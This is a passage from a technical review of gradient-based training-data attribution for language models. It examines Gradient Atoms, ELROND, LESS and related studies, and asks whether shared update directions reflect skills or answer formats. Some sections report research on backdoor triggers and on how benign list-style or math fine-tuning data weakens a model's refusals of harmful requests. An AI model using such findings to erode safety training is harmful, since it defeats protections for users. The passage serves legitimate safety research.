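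Coherence falls quickly as documents become less similar to their atom. If each document's vector has a cosine similarity of $a$ with the atom, and the remaining parts of the vectors are orthogonal to each other, then any two documents have a similarity of $a^2$. On this assumption, a coherence of 0.725 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.85 with the atom, and a coherence of 0.1 to about 0.32. An atom with a coherence of 0.1 would then account for a tenth of the squared length of its documents' vectors.

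Even 0.1 is far above what random directions would give. Two random directions in 6,800 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.012, and the average over many pairs is close to zero. But real gradients may all share a component related to answering instructions in general, so the right baseline would be the average similarity between randomly chosen documents.

### How atoms relate to influence scores

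Since a document's position is roughly a sum of atoms, its influence score is roughly a sum of the atoms' scores. Substituting the dictionary into the dot product gives

$$I(z_i,q)=\phi(q)\cdot\phi(z_i)\approx\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert\sum_k c_{ik}\,\big(\phi(q)\cdot d_k\big)$$

For a query at (2, −1), the first atom's score is 2 and the second's is −1. Weighting these scores by the coefficients of the earlier document at (0.8, 0.6) gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, which is the dot product of the document and query vectors. The penalty shrinks the coefficients to 0.7 and 0.5, so the estimate becomes 0.9.

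This follows from the formula, but Rosser didn't test it. If it worked well, an engineer with a new query could score 500 atoms instead of every document and see which kinds of training data mattered. The error would be the query's product with the part of the document the atoms leave out. That part is likely to be largest for documents that resemble no others, so a single document from which the model learned one strange fact could score near zero in this approximation, even if its exact score was high.

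Atoms also have the same problem with large groups as the influence function. In the earlier example with one parameter, nine documents had the target 1 and one had the target 0. After scaling, all ten vectors are 1 or −1, so a single atom describes them perfectly, and the signs separate the nine from the one. Gradient Atoms would therefore find the right group, but the influence function would still estimate the effect of removing the nine as −0.09, when the actual effect is −0.9. The method finds documents that act together but doesn't predict their combined effect.

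### What the atoms contained

Rosser learned 500 atoms from the 5,000 documents. Five had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. The table lists the top five and a selection of lower-ranked ones.

| Rank | Coherence | Documents using the atom | What the top documents have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 139 | Trivia questions with an answer of one word or number |
| 2 | 0.672 | 110 | Correcting and editing sentences |
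| 3 | 0.647 | 156 | Yes/no and true/false questions |
| 4 | 0.643 | 124 | Simple arithmetic |
| 5 | 0.614 | 176 | Sorting items into categories |
| 14 | 0.230 | 57 | Asking for input that the user left out |
| 16 | 0.201 | 25 | Writing code in several languages |
| 23 | 0.154 | 45 | Essays and other long texts |
| 34 | 0.118 | 37 | Mathematical word problems |
| 38 | 0.111 | 47 | Refusing because the request is unclear |
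| 41 | 0.103 | 143 | Bulleted lists |

It is impressive that Gradient Atoms found separate atoms for arithmetic and sentence editing without being given any labels. The atoms group documents by type of task rather than by topic. In several cases, an atom's label describes the form of the answer as much as the skill behind it. Kim and colleagues also found that gradient-based methods favour the form of the answer.

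In a typical document behind the "refusal" atoms, the instruction is to summarise a text that isn't attached, and the response asks for the text. Tracing this habit is useful, but the label could mislead readers interested in safety, because the documents don't contain refusals of harmful requests. The results therefore don't show whether the method could find the documents that teach a model to turn down a request for a weapon.

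Most of the dictionary is much less coherent, with the other 457 atoms scoring 0.1 or less. The five most coherent atoms have 705 uses in total, so they cover at most 14% of the documents. Many of the top 50 atoms also overlap. Several are about writing code, three are about correcting grammar or editing sentences, and at least four are about short factual answers. One would expect this splitting from a routine that assigns atoms to frequent combinations.

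The labels come from reading the 20 documents that use each atom most. This is a reasonable start, but a reader who expects a theme will often find one, and some labels, such as "neutral informational answers", would fit a large part of any instruction dataset. The label for one atom, described as database queries, search patterns and technical expressions, is based on only nine documents.

The results are also unsurprising, since anyone who had skimmed the dataset could have guessed that it taught trivia, grammar and arithmetic. The main argument for working without queries is that doing so might reveal something nobody would guess. A better test would be to hide an unwanted behaviour in the data and see whether someone who didn't know what the behaviour was could find it using the dictionary. Kowal and colleagues did something close to this with their story-writing model when they ranked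 the documents behind a hidden trigger without using any knowledge of the trigger.

Running the method took less than half an hour, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC. Computing the gradients took 170 seconds on eight A100 GPUs. The remaining steps ran on CPUs, including 15 minutes to learn the dictionary. The compute required doesn't depend on how many behaviours someone later examines, which is an advantage over scoring every document for every query. But 5,000 documents is a small dataset, and we can't tell from Rosser's experiment how many atoms a pretraining corpus would need.

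### Steering with atoms

The last step converts an atom back into a change to the parameters. In terms of the influence formula, the movement that corresponds to atom $k$ with strength $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta=-s\,Q\Lambda^{-1/2}d_k$$

with zeros for the components that the method discarded. Multiplying this by the query's gradient shows that the query's loss should fall by about $s$ times the atom's score for the query. In the four-document model, for instance, the atom (−1, 0) has a score of 1.41 for the usual query. Moving by $s=0.1$ should therefore lower the loss by 0.141, and it actually falls by 0.131. A negative $s$ moves the model the other way and should weaken the behaviour.

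Rosser used converted atoms to *steer* the fine-tuned model, which means adding them directly to its parameters without further training. The experiment covered five behaviours. These are the clearest results:

| Behaviour | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists, strengthened | 33% | 94% |
| Refusing unclear requests, weakened | 50% | 0% |
| Writing code, weakened | 42% | 28% |

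The large increase in bulleted lists is the best evidence in the paper that an atom can control a behaviour. The atom for bulleted lists ranks only 41st for coherence, so the ranking may be a poor guide to which atoms are worth steering with.

Rosser describes all five behaviours as suppressed to near zero, but code fell only from 42% to 28%.

Reductions in a behavior are also weaker evidence than increases. Strong steering made the model's text less coherent, and an incoherent model will write fewer polite refusals and working programs whichever direction it was steered in. Incoherence alone is much less likely to produce bulleted lists 94% of the time. A convincing reduction would need to leave the model's other abilities roughly intact.

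### Would a random direction do the same?

Rosser didn't compare the atoms with random directions of the same length. That comparison matters because even a random direction can look as if it controls something specific. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the parameters of pretrained language models, and in larger models a substantial share of these changes improved performance on a given task. When they tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, code, stories and chemistry, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

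Much of the improvement came from correcting the form of the answers. In one experiment, Gan and Isola made 3,000 randomly changed copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, kept the 50 best and took a vote among their answers to school mathematics problems. For 19.0% of the problems, the original model's answer was right but in a form that the checker rejected, and the new models corrected the form. For another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the new one was right.

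Choosing the best 50 out of 3,000 is much more favourable than trying one random direction, so these figures don't suggest that a random direction would have raised bulleted lists to 94%, and it would be surprising if one did. But a random update of the same size could plausibly have caused the smaller change in code, of 14 percentage points.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model's parameters unchanged and added a random constant to its *logits*, the scores it gives to each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the parameters. Their analysis suggests that small parameter changes act mainly by shifting the logits. An atom for bulleted lists might likewise do little more than make the bullet symbol more probable at the start of a line. A further control would be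 to raise that symbol's logit by hand and compare the results with the atom's, to see whether the atom does anything else.

A related worry is that readable atoms may not be good evidence that the decomposition is right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this for sparse autoencoders, which do to a model's activations roughly what Gradient Atoms does to gradients. They trained some autoencoders normally and others with parts fixed at random values or held close to them. On an automatic test of how easily the features could be interpreted, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through the features, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

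The same work tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

A sparse dictionary of gradients could easily have the same bias, because capturing a pattern found in many documents reduces the total error more than capturing one found in a few. That would be a drawback in a method meant to reveal unsuspected behaviour, which may well come from only a few documents.

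Completely random atoms can't explain Rosser's results, however. A random atom would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.012 with a document, far below the penalty of 0.1, so practically every coefficient would be zero. The autoencoders had tens of thousands of features, which makes a chance match much easier. A harder baseline would use the vectors of 500 randomly chosen training documents as atoms. If these produced groups that were just as easy to label, the dictionary would add little to the observation that similar documents have similar gradients.

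### ELROND, a similar method for images

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) ran two of the checks that Gradient Atoms lacks. It studies *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into an image that fits a prompt. The same prompt gives a different image each time, and ELROND looks for the ways these images can vary.

ELROND generates many images from one prompt and uses the differences between them to compute gradients with respect to the prompt's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. It then splits these gradients into directions, either with a sparse autoencoder or with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation as possible. Adding one of these directions to the embedding might, for example, change the breed of a dog in the image. Like Gradient Atoms, ELROND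 splits up a collection of gradients to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't use any training documents, so it can't attribute anything to the training data.

In one check, Skierś and colleagues tested ELROND on 100,000 small images of squares, triangles and circles, for which the correct number of directions was known. The squares varied only in colour, which takes three directions. The triangles also varied in size, for a total of four, and the circles in size and position, for a total of six. ELROND's directions covered more than 90% of the correct space for every shape. Its main error was using eight directions for circles instead of six.

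Nobody knows the correct directions for large image models, so ELROND compared its directions with random ones of the same length. It generated 2,000 pairs of images for each of five subjects, one image before a direction was applied and one after, and measured how different the two looked.

| Subject | Random direction | ELROND's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.068 | 0.230 |
| Dog | 0.073 | 0.223 |
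| Car | 0.085 | 0.249 |
| Person | 0.091 | 0.261 |
| Monster | 0.095 | 0.288 |

ELROND's directions changed the images about three times as much. To check whether these changes were meaningful, Skierś and colleagues asked a vision-language model what had changed most in a sample of image pairs. In more than 96% of cases, it picked the attribute that was supposed to vary rather than the background, composition or style.

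Their results also give some reason to think that Rosser was right to prefer a sparse dictionary. They used the directions to restore variety to a fast image model whose output had become repetitive, and measured how closely its images then matched those of the slower model it was copied from. Sparse directions gave a closer match than PCA for all five subjects, and for monsters, PCA made the match slightly worse than doing nothing. However, gradients with respect to a prompt may have a different structure from gradients with respect to parameters.

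Both checks would carry over to Gradient Atoms quite easily. An engineer could fine-tune a model on a mixture of tasks with known labels, count how many tasks had their own atom, and repeat the steering with random directions. A good result wouldn't guarantee that every atom has a clear interpretation, since Skierś and colleagues report that some of ELROND's directions don't.

### The missing retraining test

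Rosser also didn't remove an atom's documents and retrain the model, so the claim that these documents caused the behaviour is untested. Steering doesn't test it either, because it shows only that moving the parameters in a certain direction changes what the model does. The model might have acquired the behaviour from other documents.

This is a serious possibility here because Rosser started from a version of Gemma that Google had already trained to follow instructions. That model could write bulleted lists and do simple arithmetic before Rosser trained it on any of the 5,000 documents. A group of documents may have gradients that share a direction because they all exercise an ability the model already had, in which case deleting those documents would change very little.

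Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* includes the kind of test that would settle it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied an open language model that had started to comply with certain harmful requests during a late stage of training, in which each document is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers ranked the documents by comparing the model's activations on the two answers with a direction that represented the unwanted behaviour. Retraining without the top 30,000 of the 378,000 documents reduced harmful responses by 63%. They also removed random documents for comparison.

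Goodfire then tried to find such behaviours without a query, by clustering the similarities between test prompts and training documents. This revealed the growing compliance with harmful requests, though Goodfire doesn't claim that the clusters alone would have been enough to identify the exact behaviour. The preferred answers complied with the requests in one cluster but refused them in another, so the documents in the second cluster were meant to teach the opposite of what the model had learned. Deleting every document associated with harmful requests would also have removed these examples of refusal.

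The same could happen with an atom, whose documents can have coefficients of either sign. For bulleted lists, a fair test would delete, from the 143 documents that use the atom, only those whose coefficients point towards writing lists, and fine-tune again from the same starting model. It would then compare the rate of bulleted lists with the rate after deleting the same number of random documents, and with the rate in Gemma before any of this fine-tuning.

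## Do shared update directions reflect skills or answer formats?

Rosser's atoms included one for arithmetic, one for yes/no questions and one for bulleted lists. Arithmetic sounds like a skill and the other two sound like answer formats, but the method found all three by looking for documents with similar gradients. Researchers disagree about whether this similarity usually means that the documents teach the same skill or mainly reflects the form of their answers.

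If an atom labelled "arithmetic" actually represents the format "reply with a bare number", deleting its documents might change how a model presents its answers without making it worse at arithmetic.

### The case for skills

Xia and colleagues write that LESS, their gradient-based method for choosing training data, "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds documents that need the same reasoning as the target. Their main example is a question in Bengali about the year of Bengal's partition, with a passage that contains the answer. BM25 and a method based on the model's internal representations both picked other Bengali documents, one a fill-in-the-blank exercise and the other a test of recognising hate speech. LESS picked an English question about the year when quantum computing proved possible, also with a passage containing the answer. The difference in language and topic suggests that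 LESS matched the skill, but the answers also share a format, since both are little more than a year.

Clustering results are open to the same doubt. Sridharan and colleagues call their groups "latent skills" and think they reflect "functional roles". They interpret one mathematical cluster, with terms such as "frac", "sqrt" and "proof", as formal presentation, and another, with "prime", "matrix" and "loop", as algorithmic reasoning. However, "frac" and "sqrt" are also commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so the documents in the first cluster may simply share a notation. Rosser cites the 98.7% score of Wu and colleagues as confirmation that gradient clusters recover "functional groupings", but those clusters separated solutions by which of two language models had written them.

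Ordinary datasets can't show whether shared update directions reflect skills or answer formats, because particular skills tend to be tested in particular formats. Tests of factual knowledge are often multiple choice, school mathematics problems usually end in a number, and programming exercises end in code. A method that matched only formats would therefore appear to match skills on most of these datasets.

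### Earlier signs that format matters

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to say whether one sentence follows from another, answering "True" or "False". To isolate the effect of format, they also computed gradients with the labels shuffled, which keeps the two possible answers but removes their connection to the sentences. At the start of fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the shuffled and real gradients was close to 1, so the model was learning almost nothing but the format. After 300 steps, it also answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False".

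By step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, which suggests that format matters less once the model has learned it. But this figure is harder to interpret than the earlier one. Once the model has begun to learn the task, many of the shuffled labels conflict with what it has learned, so their gradient also pushes it to unlearn the task.

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) noticed patterns in format while studying why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They looked for harmless documents whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe answers to the same requests. When the harmful answers concerned illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 documents from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, asked for a list. When they concerned hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were about mathematics or unit conversion.

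They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmless documents at a time and measured how often it fully complied with harmful requests. It never did so before fine-tuning.

| Training documents | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Random | 13% |
| Random requests for lists | 39% |
| Random documents, with the answers rewritten as lists | 56% |
| Random mathematical questions | 56% |
| Chosen by gradient | 67% |

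The rewritten answers are the most informative case because their format changes while their content stays almost the same. He and colleagues suggest that lists teach the model to begin with something like "1." instead of an apology. This is good evidence that format can change what a model learns. It is weaker evidence about gradients in general, because the study used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where format is especially prominent.

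### Varying the task and the format separately

In September 2026, Kim and colleagues published the first direct comparison across datasets. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. They then wrote the questions from each benchmark in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

- **Binary judgement:** True/False or Yes/No.
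- **Choice of four options:** labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- **Structured text:** JSON, a notation for data in which an answer might read {"answer": "Paris"}.

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on only the answer. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors, so that answers wouldn't look similar just because they shared tokens. They compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets $A$ and $B$.

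This average, $\hat c(A,B)$, is hard to compare between datasets because some have much noisier gradients than others. Kim and colleagues correct for this by assuming that each gradient, scaled to unit length, combines a direction $\mu_A$ common to the whole dataset with noise $\eta_i$ specific to the example:

$$g_i=\sqrt{c_A}\,\mu_A+\sqrt{1-c_A}\,\eta_i$$

If the noise is independent and averages to zero, two examples from $A$ have an expected cosine of $c_A$. An example from $A$ and one from $B$ have an expected cosine of $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$ times the cosine between $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Dividing by the square root therefore gives the similarity of the common directions:

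$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

For example, if the average cosine is 0.16 within one dataset, 0.25 within the other and 0.08 between them, the corrected similarity is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4.

The table shows the typical corrected similarity for each kind of pair.

| What the datasets share | Example | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Format class only | Mathematics with options A–D, science with options 1–4 | About 0.4 |
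| Task only | Mathematics with options A–D, mathematics as True/False | About 0 |
| Neither | Mathematics with options A–D, science as True/False | −0.001 |

Update directions kept much of their similarity when the task changed but the class of answer format stayed the same. The similarity disappeared when the same questions used a different class of format.

The same ordering appeared at ten points in OLMo's pretraining, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and at ten points in Pythia's training. It also held after each stage of OLMo's later training, for OLMo models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and for both base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The ordering is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model.

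### What the comparison leaves open

At a similarity of 0.4, the common direction of one dataset accounts for only about 16% of the squared length of the other's, so the directions of datasets with the same class of format still mostly differ. Some of that difference could reflect the task. Kim and colleagues' two main averages don't measure how much similarity increases when datasets with the same format also share a task, which is what matters when someone searches a collection of documents that all look alike.

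In an example from Xia and colleagues, the query was a multiple-choice question about elementary mathematics. LESS selected a multiple-choice question about ratios, while the method based on internal representations selected one about a school bully. Every answer was a letter, so answer format can't explain why LESS selected the question about ratios. This is only one example, but it shows how content could matter even when the format is the same.

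The corrected similarity is also effectively the cosine between two datasets' average gradients, so it reflects only what the examples have in common. Each average covers 4,096 pairs, of which at most 64 compare a question with the same question in another format. Even if the gradients within each of those pairs were identical, they would raise the uncorrected average by only 0.016. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether two documents that teach the same fact in different formats have similar gradients.

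Changing the format may also change the skill. A True/False question requires the model to check a proposed answer, a four-option question requires it to compare several, and the JSON version requires it to produce one. If checking an answer and producing one are different skills, all of Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with gradients reflecting skills. The results do count against the idea that gradients mainly reflect a subject or ability such as science or arithmetic.

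The data also covers a narrow range. All five benchmarks consist of questions in English, JSON is the only structured format, and there are no essays, lists or worked solutions. The gradients come from fine-tuning examples, so the results don't contradict the evidence from Ruis and colleagues that pretraining documents can teach mathematical procedures.

### What LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also examined the documents that LESS selected for three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exams), BBH (reasoning problems) and TydiQA (questions in nine languages). They labelled each answer's format using simple rules, which agreed with manual labels on 27 of 30 examples. For each benchmark, LESS picked more than the expected share of documents in the benchmark's own format. The shares of the selection below are calculated from the ratios they report.

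| Target | Format of its answers | Share of the pool | Share of the selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A letter | 0.9% | About 3% | 3.7 |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | About 8% | 2.4 |
| TydiQA | A short answer | 25.1% | About 48% | 1.9 |

The ratio for MMLU is the highest, but letters made up only a small part of its selection. The figures for BBH depend heavily on the labels, because the rules missed most of the written-out reasoning in the pool. When Kim and colleagues also counted every document from a source devoted to such reasoning, the ratio fell to 1.7. By that count, written-out reasoning would make up about 64% of the selection.

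Xia and colleagues' own figures on answer length suggest the same conclusion and don't depend on these labels. Answers selected for MMLU were on average a seventh as long as random ones, and those selected for TydiQA were about two fifths as long. Those selected for BBH, where the target answers include reasoning, were almost as long as random ones.

The audit is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison, because tasks and formats still occur together in the pool. Documents that end in a letter may also contain more exam questions, so a method that matched skills would select more of them too. But the audit shows that the pattern appears in a method people use, with Adam's updates and a model that has already been partly fine-tuned.

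A preference for documents in the target's format isn't necessarily a fault. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on such documents often improves benchmark scores, and they dispute only the explanation for LESS's success. The explanation matters most when the target's format differs from the one in which the model will use the skill. For example, someone who wants a model to discuss medicine in conversation might use multiple-choice medical questions as the target and get documents that teach the model to answer with a letter.

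### What this means for clusters and atoms

Rosser argues that atoms capture how a model responds rather than what it responds about. This could describe either skills or formats, since "how" covers both a method of reasoning and a layout. Of the five atoms used for steering, three are named after formats (yes/no answers, bulleted lists and numbered lists). Rosser measured all five by matching patterns in the text. A response counted as a bulleted list if at least two lines began with a bullet, and as code if it contained a marked code block, whether or not the code worked. Rosser concedes that these tests measure surface formatting. The steering results therefore show that atoms can control the form of an answer, but not whether they can control an ability.

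The arithmetic and grammar atoms are harder to classify because the documents in each could share a skill, a form or both. Simple arithmetic usually has a short numerical answer, and correcting a sentence usually means repeating most of it. Arithmetic and trivia have separate atoms even though both have very short answers, some of them numbers, which is some evidence that the atoms reflect more than form. But the questions in the two groups also look different, so this doesn't establish that the atoms represent calculation and recall.

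### Could a curvature correction bring out the task?

Kim and colleagues used raw gradients, while Rosser corrected the gradients with EK-FAC before looking for atoms. In principle, this could make a large difference. EK-FAC measures the curvature along a direction by the average squared gradient, so the correction shrinks directions in which many documents have large gradients, and these could well include directions that reflect answer format.

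Suppose a dataset has two formats and two tasks, with all four combinations equally common. Each gradient has one component of 2 or −2, depending on the format, and another of 1 or −1, depending on the task. Two documents with the same format but different tasks have a cosine of (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. Two with the same task but different formats have a cosine of −0.6. The average squared components are 4 and 1, so the correction divides the components by the square roots, 2 and 1. Both cosines then become 0, and format no longer counts for more than task. With a damping of 1, the cosines are about 0.23 and −0.23, so format still counts for more than task, but by less than before the correction.

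Real gradients contain a lot of noise, which the correction can amplify along with the task signal. Rosser's version keeps only the 50 leading components for each parameter matrix, so if format takes up most of the directions of highest curvature, the task signal may be lost before the correction can help. The published coherence scores use the raw gradients, not the corrected vectors, so format could dominate the ranking of atoms even if it doesn't dominate the atoms themselves.

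In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that the strongest directions can hide useful differences. They wanted to choose long worked solutions that would prepare a model for a particular mathematics exam. Just 50 directions accounted for 87–89% of the variance in the solutions' gradients. Rankings based only on those directions revealed which of five exams was the target 56% of the time, compared with 71% for rankings based on what was left after removing both those directions and the average gradient. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

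The practical benefit was smaller. With 3,000 training examples, subtracting the average gradient raised the average score on four exams from 44.9 to 45.3, and also removing the strongest directions raised it to 45.9. Training on randomly chosen examples gave 41.4. Lee and colleagues don't know what the 50 directions represent. All the documents were long mathematical solutions, so the directions can't simply separate single-letter answers from JSON, though they could reflect length or style.

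Another option is to give some parts of the model more weight than others. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned an image model on 600 pictures, each illustrating a subject, a style or a background. They then generated images that combined all three and traced each element back to its training pictures. The best layers for tracing differed between elements, which suggests that suitable weights could separate style from content. Kim and colleagues propose trying this on answer formats.

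Li and colleagues learn the weights automatically by starting from the documents that an existing method ranks highest and adjusting the weights to raise those documents' scores. If the existing method ranks documents with the right format above those with the right content, this could strengthen that bias.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

A better test of Gradient Atoms would use training data in which task and format vary independently. For example, 10 tasks in 10 formats, with 50 documents for each combination, would total 5,000 documents, the number Rosser used. The formats should include lists and worked solutions as well as short answers. The researcher would fine-tune a model on all the documents, decompose the gradients, and count how many of each atom's documents come from each task and format, separately for positive and negative coefficients.

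| If gradients mainly reflect | A typical atom's documents would have |
|---|---|
| Skill | One task and many formats |
| Format | One format and many tasks |
| The combination | One task and one format |

Running the decomposition on both raw and corrected gradients would show whether the correction changes the answer. For a fair comparison, both versions should keep enough components to include the weaker directions. Repeating the analysis at several points during fine-tuning would also be useful, because Wang and colleagues' results suggest that format could dominate at first and matter less later. Some combinations, such as a sum written as a bulleted list, would be unfamiliar to the model at the start, which would exaggerate the effect of format.

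Steering could then test whether an atom represents a skill or an answer format. If it represents arithmetic, strengthening it should make the model more accurate at new sums, whether the answer is a number, a letter or part of a list. If it represents short numerical answers, strengthening it should make the model give more of them, even when a question doesn't call for a number, without making it more accurate at sums.
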